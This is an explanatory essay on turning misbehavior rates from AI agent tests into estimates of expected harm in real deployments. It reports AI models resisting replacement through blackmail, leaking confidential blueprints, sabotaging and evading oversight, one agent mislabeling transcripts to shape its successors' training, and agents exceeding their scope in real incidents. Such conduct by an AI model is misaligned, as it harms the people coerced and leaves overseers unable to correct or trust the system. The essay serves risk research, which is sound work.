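# From misbehavior rates in AI agent tests to expected harm in real deployments

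## What a misbehavior rate from a test does and does not say

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task. It reads files, sends email, runs code, and chooses its next step from what it finds. Developers test agents in simulated workplaces, where they put the model under pressure, repeat the episode many times, and record the percentage of runs in which it does something harmful. Anyone deciding whether to give an agent access to a company's real email needs a different figure, which is how much harm to expect from it in ordinary use.

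A model can misbehave in most runs of a test even when no such behavior is known from real deployments. In a study published in June 2025, the AI developer Anthropic had models from several companies act as the email agent of a fictional firm. The agent learned from the firm's messages that an executive was about to have it replaced and was hiding an affair. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models, blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Anthropic wrote in the same study that it knew of no such behavior in real deployments of its own or anyone else's models.

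Both statements can be true. The researchers wrote the scenario so that every run contained the planned replacement and the compromising emails, and they repeatedly revised their prompts to make a harmful response more likely. The statement about real deployments covers runs that nobody arranged. If, to take an invented figure, one real run in ten million put a model in a comparable position, a model that blackmails 96 times out of 100 in that position would make about one attempt per ten million runs. A developer could go a long time without hearing of an attempt, both because attempts would be rare and because it would learn only of those that somebody noticed and reported.

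### Runs, conditions and exposure

The unit of counting is the agent run, a single episode in which an AI model uses tools to pursue a task, from its instructions to its last action. A conditional misbehavior rate is the share of runs in which the model takes a specified harmful action, counting only runs that meet specified conditions.

A misbehavior rate depends on which behavior the test counts. In one run of the 2025 study, a model wrote to the executive's wife instead of blackmailing the executive. It posed as an automated security system and tried to set off a crisis that would delay the shutdown. A strict count of blackmail would exclude this run.

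The conditions in tests of this kind are mostly of three sorts, and each has a dull equivalent in any office.

An agent faces a goal conflict when it cannot meet its assigned goal without going against an instruction, a rule or a wish of the people it works for. For example, a manager tells an agent to pay every supplier invoice by Friday. Company rules require a second signature on large payments, and the colleague who signs them is on leave until Monday.

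A threat is the prospect of a loss to the agent or its goal, such as replacement, shutdown, lost access or certain failure of the task. For example, the same agent reads, while sorting the shared inbox, that the finance department will switch to a rival product if invoices go out late again.

An opportunity is information, access or permissions that make a harmful action possible and apparently useful. For example, the agent can open an absent colleague's mailbox, and the payment system accepts any approval sent from that address.

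The exposure rate is the share of real agent runs in which goal conflict, threat and opportunity occur together. None of the three would alarm anyone alone, but together they give the agent a reason to forge an approval, for example, and the means to do it. This is a strict count, since some models in the 2025 study misbehaved with only the threat or only the conflict present. With neither present, Anthropic recorded only one harmful run in its control tests, in which a model leaked documents.

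Expected harm is the average total harm over a stated number of runs. It equals the expected number of harmful events multiplied by their average severity. The number of events depends partly on the exposure rate, which a laboratory test does not measure.

### What winter roads show about base rates

A condition's base rate is how often it occurs in the whole population, regardless of its consequences. People tend to neglect base rates when the consequences are vivid. Road safety researchers have to consider base rates because they must explain both why ice is dangerous and why most accidents happen without it.

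Norrman, Eriksson and Lindqvist (2000), in *Relationships between road slipperiness, traffic accident risk and winter road maintenance activity*, matched police reports of 246 accidents in southern Sweden with readings from roadside weather stations. They classified the road surface at the time of each accident as having one of ten kinds of slipperiness or as not slippery. For each kind, they compared the number of accidents with the number expected if accidents were spread evenly over the hours of the month.

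Rain or sleet on a frozen road was the most dangerous condition, with 11.6 times the expected number of accidents. Snow on a frozen road had 6.1 times the expected number, but it accounted for 36% of the accidents on slippery roads, compared with only 13% for rain or sleet, because snow was more common. In the northern part of the study area, stations recorded about 260 hours of it over three winters, compared with about 90 hours of rain or sleet on a frozen road. Roads that were not slippery had 0.7 times the expected number of accidents but still accounted for about two thirds of the total, because roads are not slippery most of the time.

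The figure of 11.6 matters to a driver about to set out over frozen rain, but a road authority dividing a budget also needs the hours.

The hours are often harder to get. Pöllänen (2010), in *Wintertime road conditions and accident risks in passenger car traffic*, defined the risk of a road condition as the number of accidents in it divided by the distance driven in it. By that measure, the risk of a fatal accident on Finnish main roads was 4.9 times as high in slush and loose snow as on a bare surface, though inspectors found slush or loose snow in only 3% of their observations. Pöllänen warned that nobody has precise data on the distance driven in each condition, even though Finland's road administration sends people out to inspect the roads. The risk on wintry surfaces was also higher where they were rarer, and higher in the south of Finland than in the north. So even the risk given ice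 varies from place to place, and a figure from Lapland would be too low for Helsinki.

*Accident risk of road and weather conditions on different road types* (2019) explicitly accounts for exposure by comparing the conditions met by a vehicle picked at random from traffic with those present at 10,646 accidents on 43 Finnish main roads. If the two distributions differ, the condition affects the risk. The counterpart for AI agents would be to pick runs at random from real use and record whether each contained a goal conflict, a threat and an opportunity. Laboratory testers instead create these conditions deliberately and count how often agents misbehave. Their results measure how agents behave under those conditions, but not how often the conditions arise in real use.

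### Capability, tendency, exposure and severity

Public discussion of test results often fails to distinguish what a model can do, what it tends to do under stated conditions, how often those conditions occur, and how much harm results.

Capability is what a model can do. An agent that cannot find the compromising email, or cannot work out what it implies, will not blackmail anyone, however strong the pressure. But capability alone does not determine behavior. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that offers agents dangerous tools and applies pressure to use them, found little connection between a model's general capability and its tendency to act safely under pressure. The tests are intended to show what models would do if they had such tools, so every percentage they produce is conditional on the model having them.

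Researchers usually call such a tendency a propensity, and a conditional misbehavior rate is a fairly crude measure of it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) objects that most existing indicators of propensity merely aggregate a bias or tendency. An average of that kind depends on which situations the testers included, much as an exam mark depends on how hard the questions were. The paper proposes an extension of item response theory, the statistical method that examiners use to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions. So far the benchmarks built for this approach cover mild traits such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. The approach has some promise, but it does not yet provide a better measure of the propensity to blackmail.

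How often the conditions occur depends at least as much on the people who deploy the model as on the model itself. The same model can run in a chat window with no tools, or it can read all of a company's correspondence and send replies unsupervised. In the 2025 study, Anthropic recommended two steps that require no change to the model. One is to limit the information an agent can reach, which removes opportunities for misbehavior. The other is to take care before strongly instructing an agent to pursue a particular goal, which makes goal conflicts less likely.

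A misbehavior rate also does not measure how much harm results. A forged approval may cost a company nothing if the bank queries the payment, or a great deal if the money leaves the country. The same study recommended human approval for actions with irreversible consequences, which can reduce harm even if the agent remains just as likely to attempt them.

A rate of zero depends on the test just as much as a rate of 96% does. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a 2026 post on changes in its safety training, reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, so the well-known 96% figure describes models that Anthropic has since replaced. But the post also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to zero after training on similar scenarios and still misbehaved in very different situations, much more often than later models did. Anthropic acknowledges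 that its auditing cannot yet rule out scenarios in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

In September 2026 Anthropic published another pair of widely different figures, this time about attacks on real computer systems during security exercises. When Anthropic recreated the circumstances of one incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action in most runs. A search of several hundred million transcripts had found only a handful of real incidents. Those transcripts came from the company's internal work, including tests and training, and not from customers, so the search doesn't give an exposure rate for ordinary use. Anthropic describes building evaluations that represent behavior in deployment as an open research problem.

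### Two intuitions about rare situations

Since nobody has published the exposure rate, people fill the gap with a guess, and the guesses go in opposite directions.

Some argue that contrived scenarios almost never occur. In a television interview covered in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, said that the researchers in a study of AI blackmail had to revise the prompt more than 200 times, that they left the model with blackmail as the only logical result, and that a year later nobody had seen the behavior in real use.

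The scenario requires an executive with a secret, evidence of it in the work email, a plan to replace the agent within hours, colleagues who can't be reached, and an agent that can send messages without review. Each added detail makes the combination rarer. Anthropic itself thought it unlikely that any of its exact scenarios would happen, and noted that an agent usually has more options in real deployments.

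Others hold that almost everything happens somewhere, given enough attempts. In Microsoft's *One in a million is next Tuesday* (2004), a developer recalls dismissing a possible cause of a DOS 4 fault because it required a one-in-a-million coincidence. Gordon Letwin, the operating system's architect, replied that in their business one in a million is next Tuesday. Even the slow processors of the time did so much in a day that the coincidence was bound to happen. By the same reasoning, an event with a one-in-a-million chance per agent run should happen about ten times in ten million runs. Anthropic has argued similarly that the risk of a model encountering a similar scenario grows as companies deploy agents more widely and for more purposes.

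The two camps agree on the arithmetic, but each view has limits. The sceptical view is strongest for the exact scenario in the test and weaker for similar ones. That affair and deadline may never recur, but an agent could have a blocked goal and some leverage over the person blocking it in many other situations. The opposing view holds only if the chance per run is above zero and the runs differ. Letwin's processor ran the same piece of code repeatedly with slightly different timing. A million runs that all summarize meeting notes give an agent no more chances to forge an approval than one such run does. Even if a misbehavior does happen somewhere, it may not happen often or do much damage.

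The 200 revisions, which Sacks took as a sign of how remote the behavior is, do not settle the matter either. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a June 2025 post on the web forum LessWrong, defends the study by arguing that such tests show that a behavior exists and under what framing, not that it is typical. It also proposes using the time people need to elicit a behavior as a measure of how likely it is in the real world. Elicitation time seems a doubtful substitute for exposure, because testers steer towards the failure on purpose, while users are not looking for it but are vastly more numerous. There is no known way to convert effort in the laboratory into frequency outside it.

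A real case from February 2026 bears on the dispute. An autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, and the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent looked into Shambaugh's past contributions and published an article attacking his character, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*. Shambaugh believes that no human ordered the attack. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the 2025 study, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) call the incident a real-world warning sign and describe the article as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision.

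Whether the incident contradicts Sacks depends on which actions count, since the agent published an attack rather than threatening to reveal a secret. The incident does show that an agent can have its goal blocked and have a means of retaliating without a tester arranging either. We can't calculate a rate from it, because nobody counted the agents that had code rejected by other maintainers that month and moved on to the next task.

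## The arithmetic from conditional rate to expected harm

Expected harm is the misbehavior rate from a test multiplied by four other factors: the number of runs, the share of runs that meet the test's conditions, the share of misbehaviors that get past the safeguards, and the average damage from those that do.

### The chain, step by step

The exposure rate is the share of agent runs in a fixed period, such as a year, that contain a goal conflict, a threat and an opportunity. It is the product of three fractions. P(conflict) is the share of all runs that contain a goal conflict. P(threat | conflict), where the bar means "given", is the share of those runs that also contain a threat. P(opportunity | both) is the share of runs with a conflict and a threat that also offer an opportunity.

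P(misbehavior | all three) is the conditional misbehavior rate, which a laboratory test estimates. P(harm | misbehavior, safeguards) is the share of misbehaviors that cause harm despite human approval, access limits and whatever else stands in the way. Average severity, the mean damage per harmful event, converts a count into an amount:

Expected harm = runs × P(conflict) × P(threat | conflict) × P(opportunity | both) × P(misbehavior | all three) × P(harm | misbehavior, safeguards) × average severity

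The formula follows from the chain rule of probability, so it holds even if the conditions are related. Under that rule, the share of runs with two features equals the share with one feature times the share of those runs that also have the other. Each fraction must therefore be measured among the runs that met all the earlier conditions. For example, the formula uses the share of conflict runs that contain a threat, which may differ greatly from the share of all runs that do.

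### An invented example

Suppose a developer's customers start 10 million agent runs in a year, and each of the three conditions has a 1% chance of being met, given that any earlier ones are met. The model misbehaves in 50% of the runs that meet all three. One misbehavior in five causes harm, and a harmful event costs $50,000 on average. These figures are invented. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with P(opportunity | both) raised to 20%.

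| Step | Factor | Expected number | With opportunity at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Goal conflict | 1% | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Threat, given conflict | 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Opportunity, given both | 1% or 20% | 10 | 200 |
| Misbehavior, given all three | 50% | 5 | 100 |
| Harm, given misbehavior | 20% | 1 | 20 |
| Expected harm | $50,000 each | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |

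Five misbehaviors is an average over many such years. The chance of misbehavior in any one run is 5 in 10 million. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one misbehavior in the year is 1 − (1 − 0.0000005)^10,000,000, or 99.3%, even though only one run in a million meets the conditions. The expected harm is half a cent per run.

In the last column, the expected number of misbehaviors rises from 5 to 100 because customers have given the model access to more mailboxes and payment systems. The model is no more inclined to misbehave, and a retest would still give 50%.

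### A sum over kinds of situation

No single misbehavior rate fits all runs. Some models in Anthropic's 2025 study misbehaved with only a conflict or only a threat present, and the chain above leaves such runs out. In the example, 99,000 runs contain a conflict but no threat. If 1% of them offer an opportunity, and a model misbehaves in only 1% of those 990 runs, that adds about 10 misbehaviors, twice as many as the situation with the 50% rate. The situation with the lower rate adds more because it occurs far more often, which is also why snow caused more accidents than freezing rain on Swedish roads.

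The full formula therefore adds up one chain for each kind of situation k:

Expected harm = Σₖ (runs × exposure rateₖ × misbehavior rateₖ × P(harm)ₖ × average severityₖ)

Here the exposure rate for each kind of situation is the share of runs with that combination of conditions. Expected losses can be summed even if the situations are related, as Srivastava (2026) notes in *R-BED*, a preprint on evaluating AI systems as companies deploy them. The only requirement is that no loss is counted twice.

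In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) apply a similar method to AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each of a set of representative scenarios, they multiply the frequency of the triggering event, the probability that the whole sequence of steps follows, and the resulting harm. They acknowledge that their selection favors scenarios that have been common in the past, and for simplicity they leave out the usual allowance for routes that nobody modeled. A sum over listed situations has the same weakness, because situations that nobody thought of add nothing to the total.

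The definition of misbehavior also has to stay the same throughout. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sampled 100 responses to each of 90 prompts from a safety benchmark and converted the failure rates into incidents per 100,000 responses. GPT-OSS-20B had 1,262 incidents if only harmful responses counted, and 7,821 if failures to refuse and gibberish counted too. Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, had 5,361 and 19,504. Depending on the definition, Gemma failed between 2.5 and 11 times as often as GPT-OSS.

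Broadwater multiplies the failure rate by the volume of queries to get the expected number of failures. This works for queries like those in the benchmark, but applying the rate to a service's total traffic assumes an exposure rate of 100%.

### From misbehavior to loss

The last two factors in the chain come from a formula for the risks of automation. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write expected loss as P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]. F is a failure, H is harm, S is its severity, E[ ] denotes an average, and A is the level of automation. Srivastava's later version is

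E[loss | A] = P(F | A) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H, F, A]

where A now stands for the whole configured system: the model with its prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards. If the failure is a misbehavior by an agent, P(F | A) is the exposure rate times the conditional misbehavior rate. The result is the expected loss per run from this one route. Harm from a person who misuses the agent, or from an agent that behaves exactly as intended, needs a separate calculation.

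The new meaning of A matters for agents because a deployer who automates more may raise both P(F) and P(H | F, A). The earlier paper assumes that the probability of failure does not depend on the level of automation, which seems doubtful when the access that lets an agent work unsupervised also gives it opportunities to misbehave.

Srivastava calls the formula an identity and says it is not a validated model for forecasting losses. An identity holds by definition, whatever numbers go into it. A developer can use the formula to see which quantities to estimate, but the estimates have to come from elsewhere.

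An example in the earlier paper shows how easy the formula is to misuse. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released software with a configuration error and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah assume a 90% chance that a failure leads to harm and a maximum loss of $500 million, and calculate that the probability of failure was about 98% per deployment. But the left side of the formula is an average over many deployments, and $440 million was the outcome of one, so it can't be used to work out how often deployments fail.

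P(harm | misbehavior, safeguards) depends on three steps. To prevent harm, someone or something must detect the misbehavior, intervene in time and contain the effects. If these steps succeed 90%, 80% and 80% of the time, each given the one before, the safeguards stop about 58% of misbehaviors. By Srivastava's calculation, 42% of the harm then remains, if the monitor is equally likely to catch harmful and harmless misbehaviors. If it catches mostly harmless ones, more of the harm remains.

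Safeguards can also change the average severity of harm. In a hypothetical example from Srivastava, an independent check on an agent's actions reduces the chance that a failure causes harm from 80% to 1%. The average severity of the remaining harms rises from 60 to 70 units because the check misses the larger ones. The expected loss per session still falls, from 1.92 to 0.028 units, but a severity figure taken from agents without the check would be too low for agents with it.

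### Conditions that occur together

Multiplying the frequencies of the three conditions across all runs would be a simpler way to estimate the exposure rate, but it is correct only if the conditions are independent. If each occurred in 1% of runs, the product would be one in a million, the same exposure rate as in the example. There are good reasons to think the conditions are not independent.

An agent that pays invoices has deadlines that clash with approval rules, reads complaints about late payments, and can use the payment system, while an agent that summarizes meeting notes has none of these conditions. The conditions may cluster by company too, since a company that gives its agents ambitious targets may also give them broad permissions.

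Suppose the three conditions occur only in jobs like paying invoices, which make up one run in ten, and that each condition occurs in 10% of those runs, independently of the others. Each condition still occurs in 1% of runs overall. But of the 1 million runs in these jobs, 1,000 meet all three conditions, which leads to 500 misbehaviors instead of 5.

The overall frequencies of the three conditions set only very wide limits on the exposure rate. If each condition occurs in 1% of runs, the exposure rate can be anywhere from zero, if all three never coincide, to 1%, if they always do. At a 50% misbehavior rate, that means between 0 and 50,000 misbehaviors in 10 million runs. Measuring each condition separately, however carefully, would not narrow this range. Narrowing it requires recording all three conditions in the same runs.

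Some evidence suggests that misbehavior clusters by task. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, reviewed 22 incident reports and calculated from developers' figures that agents coordinated beyond their permitted scope about 47 times as often on tasks that were never solved as on solved ones. An unsolvable task is an obvious source of goal conflict. The ratio suggests that an average over all tasks would describe few of them well, though it does not show how common unsolvable tasks are in ordinary use. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) counts dependence between the steps of a scenario among the main obstacles to quantifying AI risk.

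### How errors combine

Real estimates of the factors would be very uncertain. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of incidents involving AI agents, found exposure figures in only one of its sources. A developer would have to guess most of the factors, and a guess within a factor of ten might be good.

Suppose the probabilities of the three conditions and the misbehavior rate could each be too high or too low by up to a factor of ten, or one power of ten. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and we can combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 powers of ten, or a factor of 100, so the estimate of 5 misbehaviors becomes a range from 0.05 to 500. If all four errors went in the same direction, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10,000.

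The top of the range is a little too high, because a misbehavior rate of 50% cannot be ten times too low. Knowing that rate exactly would not narrow the range much. With the rate fixed at 50%, the three conditions still give an error of √3 steps, or a factor of about 54, and a range from 0.09 to 270. More runs of the same laboratory test would improve the estimate of the rate, which developers already know better than the three conditions.

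Uncertainty also affects the chance that nothing happens. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, show this for estimates of the number of civilizations in the galaxy, which also come from multiplying uncertain factors. Their simplified example has nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is exactly 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 in 10^44. When each factor is drawn at random from that range, the galaxy is empty in 21% of simulations.

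The 99.3% in the agent example is too confident for the same reason. If the misbehavior rate stays at 50% and the tenfold range for each condition is treated as a 95% range of a normal distribution on a log scale, the chance of at least one misbehavior falls to about 82%. But the average number of misbehaviors rises from 5 to about 40, because an estimate of 5 misses 45 events if it is ten times too low and adds only 4.5 if it is ten times too high. The median is still 5, but expected harm depends on the average.

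Murray and colleagues handle uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from experts' ranges and calculates the result. Each draw takes all its values from one expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about every factor stays pessimistic throughout the calculation. This avoids treating related errors as if they were independent and cancelled out.

### Shared causes and bursts

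Real runs share models, prompt templates and task sets, so one fault can affect thousands of them at once. If the per-run rates stay the same, a shared cause doesn't change the expected number of misbehaviors, which is the sum of those rates whether or not the runs are independent. But it can make misbehaviors happen in bursts rather than scattered across runs.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that every misbehavior comes from a faulty prompt template. Each year has a 1% chance of such a fault, and a fault causes 500 misbehaviors. The expected number is still 5 a year, but the chance of at least one misbehavior in a year falls from 99.3% to 1%.

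Bouke gives general limits on the chance that at least one of N agents acts outside its permitted scope. If each agent has a probability F of doing so, that chance lies between F, when either all of them do so or none do, and the smaller of 1 and N × F. In the original example, the range is from one in two million to certainty. The expected count alone is therefore almost useless for estimating the chance of a year in which no agent does so.

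Shared causes are common because a small number of models underlie applications in many sectors (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Using several models helps less than one might hope, because different models tend to make the same errors, especially if they come from the same company or are large (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). In an experiment described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), five coding agents used 23 models and three programming languages to write 48 versions of the same program, and many versions failed in the same places. Both findings concern mistakes, so they don't prove that different models would commit blackmail in the same situations, but they make it a poor default to assume that models misbehave independently.

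A burst on this scale happened in July 2026. About 700 of OpenAI's test agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face after many of them had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Bursts can increase expected harm even when the expected number of misbehaviors stays the same. A review team that can stop five misbehaviors spread over a year may be unable to stop 500 in an afternoon, so P(harm | misbehavior, safeguards) goes up. Safeguards can also fail together. If one fails 10% of the time and another 20%, both fail 2% of the time when their failures are independent, but could both fail as much as 10% of the time when they share a weakness.

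Independent misbehaviors can also cause shared losses. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) considers firms that rely on the same software service, which a single agent could disrupt for all of them. If m is the expected number of incidents and each has a probability s of disrupting the service, the chance of at least one shared loss is 1 − e^(−sm). With 5 expected incidents and an invented 10% chance of disruption from each, the chance is 39%.

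### When a few events carry most of the harm

In the worked example, a harmful event cost $50,000 on average. That average could come from events that all cost about $50,000, or from 999 events that cost $1,000 each and one that cost $49 million. Both cases have the same expected harm but different consequences for the company.

At one harmful event a year, the company would lose about $1,000 in a typical year and have the large loss once every thousand years on average. After 100 harmful events, there is a 90% chance that its records would contain no large loss. The average cost in those records would then be $1,000, a fiftieth of the true average.

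Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method. Their experts' ranges cover only the uncertainty about the average, so the method probably underestimates the total risk when a few events are extremely costly. They recommend modeling such events separately. They also cite a US aviation rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours.

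Srivastava proposes reporting two figures besides the expected loss. A stressed loss is the loss in one severe but plausible scenario, such as the failure of a shared component, and calculating it doesn't require a probability. A tail loss is the average loss over the worst cases, for example the worst 1%. It requires a defensible distribution of losses, and where none exists, Srivastava would rather give no figure than invent one. For agents, the stressed loss is probably more useful for now, because a company can work out what its agent could do with its current permissions without knowing how often the agent would try.

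Some harms, such as a blackmailed executive losing a marriage or a career, have no natural price. For these, Srivastava suggests estimating the probability that the damage reaches a stated level, without converting the damage into money.

### Retries and long runs

The chain counts runs, but one run may consist of a single attempt at a task and another of hundreds. Bouke models a run as a series of attempts. After each attempt, the agent may have completed the task within its permitted scope, stopped safely, or taken an action outside its scope that succeeded, which Bouke calls an escape. Otherwise it tries again until it reaches a limit of K attempts. If these probabilities stay constant, the chance of an escape during the run is

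(e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

where e is the chance of an escape at each attempt and h is the chance that the run ends at that attempt in any of the three ways.

Suppose that at each attempt the agent has a 1% chance of completing the task, a 1% chance of an escape, and no chance of stopping safely. If runs are limited to 10 attempts, 9.1% of them end in an escape, and if the limit is 100, 43% do. A test with a 10-attempt limit would therefore greatly understate the misbehavior rate of a product with a 100-attempt limit, even though the model behaves identically at each attempt.

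Impossible tasks make retries more dangerous because the run cannot end in success. The same agent on an impossible task would escape in 63% of runs within 100 attempts, and eventually in all of them if nothing stopped it. If it had a 9% chance of stopping safely at each attempt, no more than 10% of runs would end in an escape, however many attempts it made.

Bouke further divides the chance of an escape into the chance that the agent tries to act outside its scope and the chance that its environment allows the action to succeed. If testers count only successful actions, their rate already includes some of the safeguards' effect, and multiplying it by P(harm | misbehavior, safeguards) may count the same safeguard twice. None of the 102 evaluations Bouke examined reported everything needed to estimate the whole process.

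The length of a run also affects exposure. An agent that works for a week reads more messages than one that works for a minute, so it is more likely to come across a conflict, a threat and an opportunity in the same run. It may also misbehave more than once, so the severity estimate has to cover the whole run. If a company merges ten short tasks into one long run, it cuts its number of runs to a tenth, but the agent still reads the same messages and has the same permissions, so the company would have to estimate every per-run factor again.

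## Experiments that vary goal conflict, threat and opportunity

The conditional misbehavior rate is the only factor in the chain that researchers can measure directly in a laboratory. If they repeat a test with one condition removed, the change in the rate shows how much that condition matters for that model in that situation.

### Goal conflict and the threat of replacement

Anthropic's 2025 study did this with 16 models. The models are now old, but several later tests reuse the study's scenarios. Besides the blackmail scenario, the study had an espionage scenario. In it, the agent worked for a military contractor, and an apparent rival firm asked it for confidential blueprints. The researchers collected 100 responses from each model under each set of conditions.

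The researchers created a goal conflict by instructing the model to serve American interests and having the company adopt a global strategy. They removed the conflict by giving the model no goal. They created a threat by adding emails announcing that a new system would replace the model that day, and removed it by adding emails promising that the model would stay. For a threat without a conflict, the emails described the new system as better at the job, with the same priorities.

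The table gives the results for seven of the models. The last column is for leaking blueprints instead of blackmail.

| Model | Blackmail, conflict and threat | Blackmail, threat only | Leak, conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
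| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |

Removing the goal conflict made little difference to how often Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, but GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing entirely. Qwen3-235B looks fairly safe in the first column and dangerous in the last. The last column covers a different harm, so the difference between the two columns doesn't isolate the effect of the threat.

*From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, reran these scenarios on 22 models and found a similar split. Small models needed both conditions to blackmail. With only a threat, they did so in 0–1% of runs, compared with 24% for the larger DeepSeek Chat.

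Anthropic's researchers also removed the harmless alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that the executive's likely successors shared his views. A real run is comparable only if it also lacks a harmless alternative. The exposure rate to use with the 96% is therefore lower than the share of real runs with a conflict, a threat and an opportunity.

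The content of the goal mattered too. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in the espionage scenario, all in conflict with the company's plans. It leaked the blueprints in 84% of runs when its goal was to protect individual autonomy, and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. A survey of real runs that recorded only whether a goal conflict was present would not distinguish these two cases.

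A single sentence about a task's purpose can create a conflict. In their 2026 follow-up, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label 18 transcripts in which another model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage such behavior in future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of 90 calls. When the prompt attached the same consequence to the opposite label, it gave the wrong label in 3% of calls, although the transcripts and the correct answer were the same. The 74% rate dropped to 50% with a lower limit on response length, because some calls reached the limit before giving a label.

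### Threat and opportunity

All of the 2025 tests, including the control runs, contained the affair and the blueprints, so they could not show how models behave without an opportunity. *AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied threat and opportunity separately.

Their design comes from the fraud triangle, a criminological model that goes back to Donald Cressey's 1953 study of embezzlers. According to the model, people commit fraud when they feel under pressure, see an opportunity, and find a rationalization that reconciles the act with their self-image. A bookkeeper in debt, for example, may be the only person who checks the accounts, and may decide that taking the money is really borrowing. Radical Compliance's *Oh Boy* (2025), a blog post for compliance officers, had already applied the triangle to AI agents the same month as Anthropic's study, as a guide to the controls companies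 would need.

Zhang and colleagues replaced pressure with a threat to one of five things that should help an agent pursue almost any goal: staying in operation, keeping its goals, reasoning better, having better tools and having more resources. They treated a goal conflict as one kind of threat, not a separate condition. They grouped opportunities by seven kinds of misconduct, such as deception, sabotage and evading oversight. They replaced rationalization with a check of the agent's written reasoning, because an agent may act without understanding the situation.

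The benchmark has 35 scenarios, one for each of the five threats in each of seven industries: finance, healthcare, law, media, office administration, sales and software. The agent has a job title, an inbox, two or three easy tasks and simulated tools. It comes across the threat and the opportunity while it works. The scenarios leave out the time pressure of the 2025 study. In one finance scenario, an agent that checks insurance claims learns that a senior adjuster wants it shut down. Its next task is to review that adjuster's expense claims, which it could hold up with baseless fraud flags. After the agent finishes its tasks, it gets one more chance to act.

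The researchers collected 25 responses per scenario from each of 10 models, or 875 per model. Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged each response, and ambiguous cases counted as good behavior. A human expert checked 105 of the judgments. Agreement on misbehavior was 0.79 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

The researchers then repeated the test without the threat, without the opportunity and without both. The table shows the share of responses with misbehavior.

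| Model | Neither | Opportunity only | Threat only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 34.5% | 34.9% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7% | 35.1% | 14.1% | 54.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.3% | 31.2% | 9.5% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% | 18.4% | 6.7% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.8% | 20.2% | 5.0% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5% | 18.1% | 2.3% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 8.9% | 2.3% | 12.5% |
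| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

When both conditions were present, the misbehavior rates of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed by 62 percentage points. When neither was present, no model misbehaved in more than 1.3% of responses, so these models very rarely misbehave in the scenarios without some cause.

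An opportunity alone was often enough to cause misbehavior. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano misbehaved slightly more with only an opportunity than with both an opportunity and a threat. The difference for nano is small enough to be chance, but Zhang and colleagues hesitate to dismiss the pattern as noise because the two models belong to the same family.

This seems to contradict the 2025 control runs, in which models had an opportunity and almost never took it. The likely explanation is that the new benchmark counts milder acts, some of which help the agent with its assigned work. In a software scenario, the company had told staff to assign bugs through a slow new web page. Grok 4.20 used the old interface because it still worked and was faster, and the judge counted this as misbehavior. Saving time gives an agent a reason to break such a rule, but an agent with no quarrel with an executive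 gains nothing from blackmailing him. The average severity in the expected-harm calculation would have to reflect these milder acts. If bug assignments are at all typical of the misbehavior that produced Grok's 36.3%, a severity based on blackmail would be far too high for most of it.

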